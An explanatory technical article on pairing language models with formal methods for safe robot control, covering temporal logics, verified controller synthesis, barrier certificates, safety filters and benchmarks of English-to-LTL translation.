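# Combining language models with formal verification and planning for safe control tasks

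## Reach-avoid tasks, formal methods and the language model's part

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program or machine meets a precisely stated requirement. Language models can read imprecise requirements, so researchers combine the two to let people with no training in logic give tasks to machines whose mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a worker might tell a warehouse robot, "Go to the dock and keep clear of the shelves." Control engineers call this a reach-avoid task. The system must move from its starting states to a target set (here, the dock) in finite time without entering an unsafe set (the space around the shelves).

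To turn this into mathematics, write x(t) for the robot's state at time t, meaning its position, its heading and whatever else matters for its motion. Let S be the set of states it may start from, T the target set (the dock) and O the obstacle set (the shelves). Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, define the task as a condition on whole trajectories:

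If x(0) ∈ S, then there is a finite time t* ≥ 0 such that x(t*) ∈ T, and x(t) ∉ O for every t with 0 ≤ t < t*.

The condition must hold from every starting state in S, so meeting it is harder than finding one good route. Other versions are stricter. Fan, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Controller Synthesis Made Real*, let the obstacles move from step to step, fix the step at which the robot must be in the target set, and require success under every disturbance within a stated bound. For a drone outdoors, the disturbance would be the wind.

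### The same task in temporal logic

Engineers usually write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. The formal requirement is called the specification, and engineers build or check a plan or controller against it. The standard choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states. Its basic units are atomic propositions such as "dock" or "shelf", each of which is true or false in each state. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has four main temporal operators. "Next p" means that p holds at the following step, "eventually p" that it holds at some step from now on, and "always p" that it holds at every step from now on. "p until q" means that q holds at some step from now on and p holds at every step before then.

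In one example run, the robot is in the aisle at steps 0 and 1, reaches the dock at step 2, backs into a shelf at step 3, and returns to the dock at step 4, where it stays. "Eventually dock" is true of this run because reaching the dock once, at step 2, is enough. "Always not shelf" is false because the robot touches a shelf at step 3. "Not shelf until dock" is true because the robot touches no shelf before step 2, and "until" places no condition on what happens after the robot reaches the dock.

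This matters for the worker's request. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, write the reach-avoid task as

eventually dock, and always not shelf.

The definition by Bayat and colleagues requires the robot to avoid obstacles only until it arrives, so the corresponding formula is "not shelf until dock". The robot that backs into the shelf at step 3 satisfies this formula but violates the one from Yin and colleagues. The English sentence fits both formulas, though the worker presumably wants the stricter one. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) lists "avoid" and "avoid until" as separate patterns. The word "never" in its example instruction, to visit a street while "never" entering a parking lot, indicates the "avoid" pattern.

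LTL also has no measure of how near is too near, or how late is too late. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic statements compare a real-valued quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the request might become

eventually within [0, 120]: distance to dock ≤ 0.5, and always within [0, 120]: distance to shelves ≥ 0.5.

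STL also measures how far a run is from violation, which is called its robustness. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that "always" takes the smallest margin over the interval, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. If the robot never comes closer than 0.8 metres to a shelf and gets within 0.1 metres of the dock, the margins are 0.3 and 0.4, and the robustness is 0.3. If it had passed a shelf at 0.4 metres, the robustness would be −0.1, a violation by ten centimetres. An optimiser can adjust a path to increase its robustness. However, Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis problems are generally undecidable for STL, whereas for LTL they are generally decidable, meaning that some algorithm always terminates with the right answer.

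### Checking a plan, constructing a controller

Model checking examines every behaviour of a model of the system to determine whether an existing plan satisfies a specification. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), for example, a language model converts an English plan into a finite graph of states. The starting conditions fix the initial state, and each action becomes a transition with preconditions and effects. The goal becomes an LTL formula of the form "eventually goal", and the model checker NuSMV checks whether the formula holds.

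When a plan violates the specification, the checker can return a counterexample, a concrete state or run that shows the engineer where the plan fails. For "always not shelf", this is a finite run that ends at a shelf. For "eventually dock", it must be an infinite run, such as a robot circling between two aisles forever.

Whether we can trust a verifier's approval depends on whether the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts anything that violates the specification on the given model. A thousand simulated runs without a collision are not a sound check, because the next run may collide. A sound verifier may still fail to approve a good plan because it runs out of time.

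Synthesis starts without a plan. An algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies the specification, or finds that none exists. Yin and colleagues point out that a fixed list of commands is enough if the model is deterministic, meaning that each command has exactly one outcome. If people wander through the aisles or the wheels slip, the robot needs a feedback controller, which picks each command based on what has happened so far. The guarantee comes from the construction, because the algorithm accounts for every behaviour of the model as it searches.

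That search can take a lot of computation. For LTL specifications of systems that react to an environment, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential. According to Tumova and colleagues, the search may fail because the specification is impossible, because the model makes overly cautious assumptions, or because the synthesis method misses some solutions. An engineer might respond by relaxing the requirement or giving the robot a new skill.

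### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can enter this process in four places, and its mistakes have quite different consequences in each.

The language model's most obvious job is to translate the request into a specification. Bayat and colleagues had GPT-4o read a description of a room with obstacles and write out the room's bounds, the starting point, the targets and the edges of each obstacle as code. Dionysos, an open-source synthesis tool, then looked for a controller. The synthesis tool is the trusted component, but the user must also trust the translation, because Dionysos can't check the specification against what the user meant. A mistake in translation can produce a controller that is proven to satisfy the wrong specification.

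Bayat and colleagues also used a checker agent, a second language model that reviews the first one's output. Its prompt includes a piece of deliberately faulty code in which a room 5 units deep has become 8 units deep, and an obstacle that should end at 6.0 ends at 6.5. The enlarged obstacle would force the robot to take a detour, or perhaps lead to a false report that no route exists. The enlarged room is worse, because a synthesis tool would treat the extra three units as free floor and could send the robot through the wall on a route it had proved safe for the wrong room dimensions. The checker agent may well catch this error, but its approval is a judgement and doesn't prove that the code is correct.

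Using a language model is more promising when it proposes a plan or controller and a sound verifier checks it. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a reasoning model receives a temporal-logic specification and writes a hardware circuit meant to satisfy it. A model checker either proves the circuit correct or produces a counterexample, which goes back to the reasoning model with an instruction to repair the design. The user relies on the model checker for correctness, so a bad proposal only wastes a round. If the reasoning model never produces a correct circuit, the only harm is the inconvenience of not having one.

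This protection covers only what the verifier checks. In the NuSMV example above, the language model also wrote the graph of states and the formula. If it misdescribes the effect of an action, NuSMV will check the wrong plan. The language model is therefore translating the task as well as proposing a solution, and verification can miss errors in the translation.

A language model can also propose a certificate or a proof. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions: it is non-negative on every starting state, negative on every unsafe state, and increasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. Together, these conditions prove that a trajectory from a starting state can never reach an unsafe state, without simulating any trajectories. *BarrierBench* (2025) uses language models to suggest such functions and tests them with an SMT solver, a program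 that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work through a small case. The system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. It starts somewhere in a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a control rule together with

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which makes the unit circle the fence. Four statements then needed proof: that the control rule stays within the permitted inputs, that B is non-negative on the starting disc, that it is negative on the unsafe disc, and that it increases everywhere on the circle. SMT solvers settled all but the last, which contains a cosine. The one solver that could handle it hit its 30-second limit. A proof-writing agent then turned to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. Two attempts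 failed on technicalities, a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument, and the third went through.

So only the solvers and Lean's checking program need to be trusted. A wrong certificate violates at least one of the inequalities, and the solver can often return a state where the violation occurs. Failing to find a certificate doesn't settle whether the system is safe, since a better function may exist. A barrier covers only the "avoid" half of the task. For the "reach" half, Tumova and colleagues use Lyapunov functions, whose values decrease as the system approaches its goal.

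In the remaining job, the model chooses the robot's actions while it moves, and a safety filter checks them before execution. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, compute a set that contains every state the robot could reach under the model's proposed moves, allowing for noise. If that set touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the moves, and if no adjustment works, it falls back on a safe manoeuvre such as braking. Safety depends on the filter and its assumptions: that the obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them at once, that it can stop within a known number of steps, and that earlier driving data adequately bound its behaviour. If these hold, a bad choice by the model can hinder the robot's progress but not cause a collision. The filter does not ensure that the robot reaches the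 dock, because a robot that stays stopped forever also meets its safety requirement.

Filters can enforce logical rules too. The Safety Chip, covered in the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), translates constraints from English into LTL and removes any action that would violate them. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a separate, trusted language model to turn general safety rules into LTL for the scene at hand. A synthesis step then produces a plan that follows the robot's proposed plan as closely as those rules allow. The paper proves that the resulting plan always satisfies the generated rules, whatever the robot proposed. The proof doesn't protect against errors the trusted model makes when writing those rules.

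The dangerous mistakes are those that change what the formal tool has to prove. A flawed candidate only wastes computing time, but the tool can still produce a guarantee from a flawed specification or system model. Even a correct specification doesn't help if the robot misjudges where it is, a case that *When the World Is the Test Suite* also lists.

### From structured English to large language models

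People gave robots formal tasks in near-English well before language models could help. Schön and colleagues divide the translators from English to formal specifications into three generations. The first generation accepted structured English, a restricted set of sentence forms, each with a fixed meaning. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas published such a translator for robot controllers in 2008, and the LTLMoP toolkit followed in 2010. These systems are predictable, but users have to learn which sentences they accept.

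From about 2018, researchers instead trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas. Gopalan and colleagues did so that year with a sequence-to-sequence model, the architecture then common in machine translation. Training data were scarce. For *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2019), 120 crowd workers supplied 810 commands covering just 27 formulas. The researchers expanded these to 6,185 commands and 343 formulas by swapping in other goal locations, which added place names but no new ways of phrasing a task. In *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (2020), Wang, Ross and colleagues tried to avoid hand-written formulas by training a parser on sentences paired with examples of the robot carrying them out. The parser guessed formulas that allowed the demonstrated behaviour but were not so loose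 that they allowed almost anything. *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021) points out that most of this work stayed with navigation, where the propositions are the names of places.

Large language models replaced the earlier networks in 2023, with systems such as *NL2TL* and the one in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*. Because these models are trained on a wide range of English, they can learn the task from a few examples in a prompt or from modest fine-tuning, and they beat the earlier networks on shared benchmarks.

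The newest work partly returns to the first generation of methods. As early as 2009, Nikora and Balcom used classifiers to sort written requirements into LTL patterns. Schön and colleagues now use a pretrained text classifier with 421 million parameters, small enough to run on a robot's onboard computer. The classifier answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and a simple program assembles the formula from the answers. The formula is always grammatical, but it may not match the instruction's meaning.

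### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these systems rest on six kinds of evidence. Theorems establish what follows from a specification, a model and a list of assumptions. Translation tests compare a language model's formulas with reference formulas. Ablation experiments add or remove one component at a time to see what each contributes, and feedback experiments measure how much a language model improves when a verifier returns its errors. Researchers also compare their systems with specialised synthesis and proof tools on the same problems, and test the systems on physical robots. Apart from the theorems, much of this evidence is limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, a broader field than robot control. It graded nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme for rating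 the certainty of evidence, and gave seven the lowest rating. Each of those seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

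## Theorems: what verified synthesis guarantees and what it assumes

A robot on a warehouse floor has infinitely many possible positions, so no program can check them one at a time. Abstraction-based controller design, also called symbolic control, replaces the floor with a finite model called an abstraction, solves the task there, and translates the solution back to the original floor. Dionysos, the tool that Bayat and colleagues connected to GPT-4o, uses this method, and *Dionysos.jl* (Calbert, Banse and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. A theorem guarantees that the finished controller meets its specification if certain assumptions about the robot, its sensors and the specification hold.

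### Turning the floor into a finite graph

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, worked through a simple vehicle that Bayat and colleagues later reused. Its state has three variables: the position (x₁, x₂) and the heading x₃. Its inputs are the rear-wheel speed u₁ and the steering angle u₂, each between −1 and 1. The state changes at the rates

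x₁′ = u₁ cos(α + x₃) / cos α,

x₂′ = u₁ sin(α + x₃) / cos α,

x₃′ = u₁ tan u₂,

where α = arctan(½ tan u₂).

The vehicle had to patrol a maze of about 10 by 10 units. Reissig and colleagues divided the maze into squares 0.2 units across and the circle of headings into 35 slices, which makes 91,035 cells. They limited the inputs to 49 combinations of speed and steering angle, each held for 0.3 units of time.

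The next step is to work out, for each input, where the vehicle could end up from any point in each cell. Reissig and colleagues compute where the centre of the cell goes, then draw a box around that end point large enough to contain the end points from the rest of the cell. A formula called a growth bound gives the size of the box. For this vehicle, not knowing the exact heading makes the final position less certain, in proportion to the speed and the time. At speed 0.9 with the wheels straight, the box extends about 0.124 units either side of its centre, compared with 0.1 for the original cell.

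The abstraction then gets a transition to every cell that the box touches. It is an over-approximation because it includes every motion the vehicle can make and some that it can't. The maze's abstraction has 37,266,181 transitions, an average of more than eight possible successors for each combination of cell and input.

The extra transitions make the method conservative, and too many of them make a solvable task look impossible. When Reissig and colleagues tried a cruder growth bound that did not depend on the vehicle's input, the number of transitions rose by 16% and the task no longer had a solution on the abstraction.

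They also approximate the task conservatively. A cell counts as an obstacle if any part of it touches an obstacle, but counts as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside the target.

### Working backwards from the dock

The solver now has a finite graph in which the controller chooses an input and any of the listed successors may follow. It starts with the set of target cells, W₀, and works backwards. To get Wₖ₊₁, it adds to Wₖ every safe cell that has at least one input whose possible successors all lie in Wₖ. There are finitely many cells, so the set eventually stops growing. The final set is the winning set, and the solver stores, for each added cell, the input that qualified it.

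A floor with four columns and three rows is small enough to solve by hand. Cell (c,r) is in column c and row r, with row 1 at the south end. The dock is at (4,1), and a shelf is beside it at (3,1). The robot can drive north, south or east. Moves north and south are exact, but the floor slopes, so a move east may end one row further south than intended. In row 1, the south wall prevents the slip.

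W₀ contains only the dock. Driving south from (4,2) always reaches the dock, so W₁ adds (4,2). Driving east from (3,2) ends at (4,2) or (4,1), both already in the set, so W₂ adds (3,2). W₂ also adds (4,3), from which the robot can drive south. W₃ adds (3,3).

The cell (2,2) is more awkward. Driving east from there leads to (3,2) if all goes well, but a slip would put the robot into the shelf. The solver therefore leaves it out and goes on to (2,3), where even a slip ends safely at (3,2). That cell joins in W₄. Then (2,2) can join in W₅, with "north" as its stored input, and the robot gives the shelf a wide berth. The full result, with the step at which each cell joins, is:

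| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 7 | 6 | shelf | 0 (dock) |

Each number is also the most moves the robot can need from that cell. Every free cell is in the winning set here, but only because of row 3. With only rows 1 and 2, the set would stop growing at (4,1), (4,2) and (3,2). A robot starting on the left might well get past the shelf, but no controller could guarantee it.

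### From the cells back to continuous motion

The controller drives the vehicle by finding the cell that contains the current state and applying the input stored for that cell. In symbols, C₁(x) = C₂(R(x)), where C₁ is the controller for the continuous system, C₂ is the controller for the abstraction, and R(x) is the cell that contains x.

Reissig and colleagues justify this with what they call a feedback refinement relation. Let F₁(x, u) be the set of states that the continuous model can reach from x under input u, and F₂(q, u) the set of successors that the abstraction lists for cell q. Let Q be a relation that links every state to at least one cell. It is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold whenever Q links x to q:

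1. Every input available at q is also available at x.
2. For every input u available at q, and every x′ in F₁(x, u), all the cells that Q links to x′ are in F₂(q, u).

The over-approximated boxes satisfy condition 2 by construction. The soundness theorem assumes that Q is such a relation and that any continuous trajectory through the cells of a successful abstract run meets the original specification. Under these assumptions, a controller that solves the abstract task also solves the continuous one, provided it reads the state through Q.

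The proof follows one trajectory and lists the cells it passes through. Condition 1 ensures that the vehicle can always apply the chosen input, and condition 2 ensures that each step in the list is a transition in the abstraction. So the list is one of the runs the solver has already considered, all of which succeed. Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse, that every abstract controller carries over in this simple way only if Q is a feedback refinement relation. The weaker relations that engineers used before could produce controllers that need the exact state or have to contain the whole abstraction, with its millions of states.

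The theorem covers only the moments at which the controller acts, not the motion between them. At speed 0.9 the vehicle travels 0.27 units between two such moments, which is more than the width of a cell, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle. Reissig and colleagues address this by tightening the specification, for instance by enlarging the obstacles, until success at those moments implies success in between.

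### A shelf in the wrong row

Now suppose that a language model reads the description of the small floor and writes the shelf's row as 2 instead of 1. The solver receives a map with a shelf at (3,2) and nothing at (3,1), and computes:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 3 | shelf | 1 |
| Row 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (dock) |

From (1,1), the stored inputs are now east, east and east. The robot drives along the south wall, where it can't slip, so it is certain to hit the real shelf at (3,1) on its second move.

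The theorem still holds. On a floor with its shelf at (3,2), this controller reaches the dock from every free cell, whatever slips occur. Rerunning the solver or simulating the controller on the same map would only confirm this. The faulty controller even appears better, because its guarantee is to reach the dock from (1,1) in three moves rather than seven.

Reading the formula might not reveal the mistake either. Calbert and colleagues note that Dionysos represents obstacles as part of the system's domain, so the error would be in the model of the floor, and the formula "not shelf until dock" could still be correct.

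### Tasks that need memory

Reissig and colleagues' vehicle had to alternate between two regions forever, so the right input depended on which region it had visited last as well as its current cell. For tasks like this, the solver translates the LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the states a robot passes through. The automaton accepts a run if it can pass through one of its accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, though it can be exponentially larger than the formula.

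The solver combines the automaton with the abstraction into a product, whose states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. A pair (x, q) leads to (x′, q′) if the robot can move from x to x′ and the automaton can move from q to q′ on reading the label of x′. The backward computation now has two loops. The inner loop finds the pairs from which the controller can force a visit to an accepting state. The outer loop removes accepting pairs from which the controller can't force another such visit, and the process repeats until nothing changes. For the maze, Reissig and colleagues needed 2.25 seconds to build the abstraction and 0.54 seconds to solve it.

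Some Büchi automata are nondeterministic, meaning that the same label may allow several next states. The right choice among them can depend on what happens later, which is a problem when the robot's own future is uncertain. Suppose the formula is "eventually always dock" and the robot waits at the dock. A passer-by may push it away at any time, but at most once, after which the robot returns and stays for good. Every possible run satisfies the formula, but a solver that has to choose the automaton's moves as the run unfolds will find no winning strategy. To accept a run, a nondeterministic automaton for this formula must at some point move to a state that requires the robot to stay docked from then on. The solver fails if it makes this move before a push, and also if it keeps waiting for a push that never comes.

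A nondeterministic automaton is enough when every move is exact, because the plan fixes the whole future in advance. For uncertain systems, Tumova and colleagues explain, the automaton generally has to be deterministic. Some formulas, including "eventually always dock", have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Deterministic Rabin automata, which use a more complicated rule for accepting runs, can handle all of LTL, but their size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) extends Dionysos from reach-avoid tasks to LTL, but the solver accepts only formulas for which it has a deterministic Büchi automaton.

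Reach-avoid tasks don't need most of this computation. "Not shelf until dock" is in co-safe LTL, the fragment where every successful run has a finite prefix that proves success. An ordinary deterministic finite automaton can recognise those prefixes.

### The cost of each extra variable

The prompt that Bayat and colleagues gave GPT-4o in 2025 describes a map of 8 by 5 units, with headings from −(π + 0.4) to π + 0.4. A resolution of 0.2 gives 40 × 25 positions and about 35 headings, or roughly 35,000 cells, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily.

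The model assumes that the vehicle can change its speed and steering angle instantly. A more realistic model would also make them state variables. If each runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, it has ten values, and the number of cells rises a hundredfold to about 3.5 million.

The number of transitions grows even faster than the number of cells. If a box overlaps two cells along each variable, each input has 8 possible successors with three variables (close to the average in the maze) and 32 with five. With 49 inputs, going from three variables to five raises the total from about 14 million transitions to 5.6 billion. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need a trillion cells at ten values per variable.

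Finer cells require a lot of computation even with three variables. Reissig and colleagues also synthesised a landing controller for a DC-9 airliner, dividing the aircraft's speed, flight-path angle and altitude into 210 intervals each. The abstraction had about 9.38 billion transitions and took 674 seconds to build, and the solver then ran for 26 seconds.

Calbert and colleagues write that none of the earlier toolboxes could solve realistic problems with more than about three dimensions. In their tests, Dionysos solved a path-planning problem in 15 seconds, compared with 598 seconds for SCOTS, an older toolbox. They attribute the difference to the synthesis algorithm, particularly a slow data structure in SCOTS. A fortyfold speed-up is useful, but each new variable multiplies the transitions by twenty, as noted above, so the speed-up allows little more than one extra variable.

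Calbert and colleagues' more ambitious idea is to stop covering the whole space with identical boxes. Dionysos can use overlapping ellipsoids, each with its own feedback rule, and build them only where the task needs them. This could help a great deal, but they had tested it only on academic examples, and the one they work through in detail has two state variables. Certificates such as barrier functions need no grid at all, but finding one is hard.

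### The guarantee as an argument

For a physical robot, the guarantee has the following form:

1. The model includes every motion that the physical robot can make.
2. The controller's reading of the state is right, to within the error that the model allows.
3. The software built the abstraction, solved it and runs the controller correctly.
4. Any behaviour that satisfies the specification on the given map is acceptable to the person who made the request.
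5. Therefore, a robot that starts in the winning set will do what that person wanted.

The soundness theorem connects the premises to the conclusion. It gives no reason to believe the premises.

Premise 1 may fail when floors get wet or loads shift. Reissig and colleagues address this by putting a bounded disturbance into the model. Their landing controller works for any error of up to 5,000 newtons in thrust and a quarter of a degree in the angle of attack. But someone has to choose the bound, and it can be too small or too large. If the robot on the small floor can slip two rows and the model doesn't allow for it, the controller is correct for the model but unsafe on the floor, because driving east from (2,3) may end at the shelf. If the engineer does allow for two-row slips, the winning set shrinks from eleven cells to five, and the robot can't start anywhere in the left half of the floor.

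Tumova and colleagues describe the same dilemma for an underwater vehicle in a current. They suggest computing the largest disturbance under which the task is still possible, so the crew can compare it with the day's conditions and decide whether to launch. Other engineers estimate the disturbance bound from recorded driving data. If the disturbance has no firm limit, synthesis can offer at most a probabilistic guarantee, which Yin and colleagues write as a probability of at least 1 − ε that the system meets its specification.

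Sensors have errors too, and a robot near the edge of a cell may look up the wrong cell. Reissig and colleagues show with a four-state example that treating this error as extra slipping can fail. In their example, states b and c need different inputs, but the sensor can report one as the other. Adding this error to the motion model produces a controller that seems to work. But if the system is in c and the sensor keeps reporting b, the controller keeps applying the wrong input and the system never reaches the target.

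Their remedy is to enlarge the cells by the measurement error, so that the cells overlap, and to require the controller to succeed whichever matching cell the sensor reports. This works for small errors, such as the five centimetres of altitude error that the landing controller allows for, but no reasonable margin covers a camera missing a shelf altogether. Tumova and colleagues list planning methods that track the probability of each possible state, but these again give probabilistic guarantees.

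Premise 3 is the easiest to support, though a proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out bugs in the program. Calbert and colleagues repeated two published SCOTS experiments and got the same controllers, which makes a serious bug in either tool less likely. In Bayat and colleagues' 2026 study, 97.27% of the correctly translated requirements that their solver supports had a non-empty winning set, and every controller synthesised from those met its specification. The theorem implies that they all should, so this result is evidence that the code implements the theorem. However, a non-empty winning set may not include the robot's current position.

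Dionysos can use a standard approximation method to compute a vehicle's motion, and the proof covers the small rounding and approximation errors only if the program adds them to the boxes. Full verification of software is possible but slow. Experts took years to produce the machine-checked proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which covers about 8,700 lines of C.

### Does the specification capture the request?

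Language models matter most for premise 4, because they write the specification. As a safeguard, Bayat and colleagues' 2026 system uses fixed rules to translate the generated formula back into English, and starts synthesis only after the user confirms the sentence. A user who reads it carefully can catch a wrong formula.

The safeguard wouldn't catch the shelf in the wrong row, because the sentence describes the formula, not the map. In the 2026 system the language model can't make that mistake, since the pipeline prepares the map and its labelled regions before any request arrives. In the 2025 system GPT-4o wrote the coordinates itself. The newer design seems clearly safer in this respect, but whoever prepares the map can still get it wrong.

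Some requirements can't be expressed in the chosen logic. LTL describes one run at a time, so it can't require that the robot always have an escape route available, whether or not it takes it. Yin and colleagues point out that this calls for a branching-time logic, which can refer to several possible futures. Reissig and colleagues mention a simpler requirement that LTL can't express, which is that something holds at every even-numbered step, with no condition on the odd ones. Their theorem still covers this requirement because they define a specification as any set of acceptable runs.

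Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, lists similar gaps in TLA+, a language that software engineers use to specify concurrent systems. TLA+ can't directly express that an outcome is possible, or that energy-saving mode never uses more power than normal mode, which requires comparing two runs. Nor can it directly express statistical requirements, such as a limit on response time in 95% of cases. Engineers can work around some of these limits by adding variables that record a run's history, or by modelling two copies of the system side by side. But no logic helps with a requirement that nobody knows how to formalise. For example, a manager may want the robot not to startle people, but someone would first have to decide what distance or speed counts as startling.

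Wayne was responding to a wave of enthusiasm in September 2026, after Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had found bugs in software by formalising it. The same post prompted Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, to argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in both, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but much of their evidence comes from other people's benchmarks. In one benchmark, frontier language models wrote formal models of real software systems that scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

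Another of their examples is a false arithmetic claim that begins "3^x = 5". An AI system that translates mathematics into formal language declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the false claim became provable from an impossible premise. Reach-avoid tasks have the same weakness. The reach-avoid definition begins "if x(0) ∈ S". If a mistranslation leaves the starting set S empty, every controller satisfies the specification, including one that drives into a shelf.

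Tolmach and Klaus recommend mechanically translating the program's source code into a model, using a translator that experts have verified. Where that takes too much work, they suggest running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. A robot's wheels and floor have no source code, so only the comparison applies to them. It can find errors in the model but cannot prove that there are none.

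For control problems with few variables, the argument that proof is no longer the bottleneck is convincing and perhaps understated. Reissig and colleagues' solver took about half a second in 2015, so proof was not the bottleneck then either. For a robot arm with twelve state variables, computation is still the first obstacle, and a perfect specification wouldn't remove it.

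## Translation tests: does the formula say what the person meant?

A synthesis tool can't check whether a formula says what the user meant, so researchers test the language model's translations separately. They take sentences paired with formulas believed to be correct, called references, then ask the model to translate each sentence and compare its formula with the reference. The score is the share of answers that agree with the references, so it depends on how the researchers compare formulas and whether the references match the meaning of the sentences.

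### Comparing formulas by meaning

The simplest way to compare two formulas is symbol by symbol, but this rejects many correct answers. Suppose the reference is "not shelf until dock" and the model writes

(not shelf until dock) and eventually dock.

Adding the requirement that the robot eventually reach the dock doesn't change the formula's meaning, because "until" already requires it. No run can satisfy the first formula and violate the second, since the robot would have to both reach the dock and never reach it.

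Giving credit for shared symbols has the opposite problem. These two formulas contain the same words in the same order and differ only in their brackets:

A: not shelf until (dock and eventually charger)

B: (not shelf until dock) and eventually charger

Suppose the robot passes the charger at step 1, reaches the dock at step 2 and stays there. B is true of this run, but A is false because it requires the robot to visit the charger once it has reached the dock. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, lists this mistake among the errors it found.

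Two formulas are equivalent if the same runs satisfy both. A program can check this with Büchi automata, even though there are infinitely many runs. To compare A and B, it builds an automaton for "B and not A" and looks for an accepting state that can be reached from the start and then returned to. Such a loop gives a run that satisfies B but not A, like the one above. The program then searches "A and not B" in the same way and finds nothing, because A is the stricter formula. The formulas are equivalent only if both searches find nothing. Bayat and colleagues ran this check with Spot, an open-source toolbox, in their 2026 study.

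### A benchmark of random formulas

Earlier benchmarks reused a few formula shapes. Bayat and colleagues instead generated random formulas so that they could vary the complexity. They used Spot to build formulas of chosen sizes from up to ten placeholder propositions and nine operators. After they discarded duplicates and formulas that were impossible or trivial, 897 remained. They then rewrote each formula to remove "implies" and to place "not" only directly in front of propositions. In 578 cases the result looked different but meant the same, which brought the total to 1,475.

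A program with fixed grammatical rules turned each formula into an English sentence. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-Chat each paraphrased that sentence, giving four English versions of every formula and 5,900 formula-sentence pairs in all. Five language models then translated the sentences back into LTL, first from instructions alone (zero-shot) and then with six worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). They also translated the formulas from VLTL-Bench, an older benchmark.

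| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Mistral Medium | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, zero-shot | 67.69% | 62.78% | 59.03% | 51.31% | 44.54% |
| Random formulas, few-shot | 68.98% | 66.75% | 59.44% | 53.53% | 46.73% |
| VLTL-Bench, zero-shot | 69.05% | 73.81% | 71.43% | 61.90% | 66.67% |
| VLTL-Bench, few-shot | 76.19% | 73.81% | 73.81% | 66.67% | 69.05% |

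Even the best model got nearly a third of the random formulas wrong, and the worked examples helped by at most four points.

The models made more errors on complicated formulas. For each model, Bayat and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct translation change with one measure of complexity while the others stay fixed. The strongest predictor was the size of the formula's Büchi automaton, with a pooled coefficient of −0.815 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval −1.169 to −0.460). An automaton one standard deviation larger therefore multiplies the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44 (e to the power −0.815), which would lower a model's accuracy from 60% to about 40%.

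The size of the smallest equivalent formula (−0.438) and the nesting of temporal operators (−0.257) also mattered. The length of the English sentence made little difference (−0.090) once the regression accounted for the formula.

The 67.69% score is an average over one particular mix of formulas, the largest of which has 80 operators and propositions, while "not shelf until dock" has only four. The models probably do much better on ordinary reach-avoid requests, but we can't tell from this score how much better.

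### A review that could only raise the scores

Bad test sentences can also lower a score. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a nested condition, a model that translates the paraphrase correctly is marked wrong. Bayat and colleagues checked for such errors by hand, but only in sentences on which all five models had failed. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, and the average score rose by 9.28 points zero-shot and 10.65 points few-shot.

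Every reviewed sentence started with a score of zero, so the corrections could only raise the average. If the 29.3% is a share of all 4,425 paraphrases, the researchers rewrote about 1,300 sentences, or 22% of the benchmark. The 9.28-point gain would then mean that the models translated about 42% of the rewritten sentences correctly. Many of the original failures presumably came from errors in the test, so the uncorrected scores were too low.

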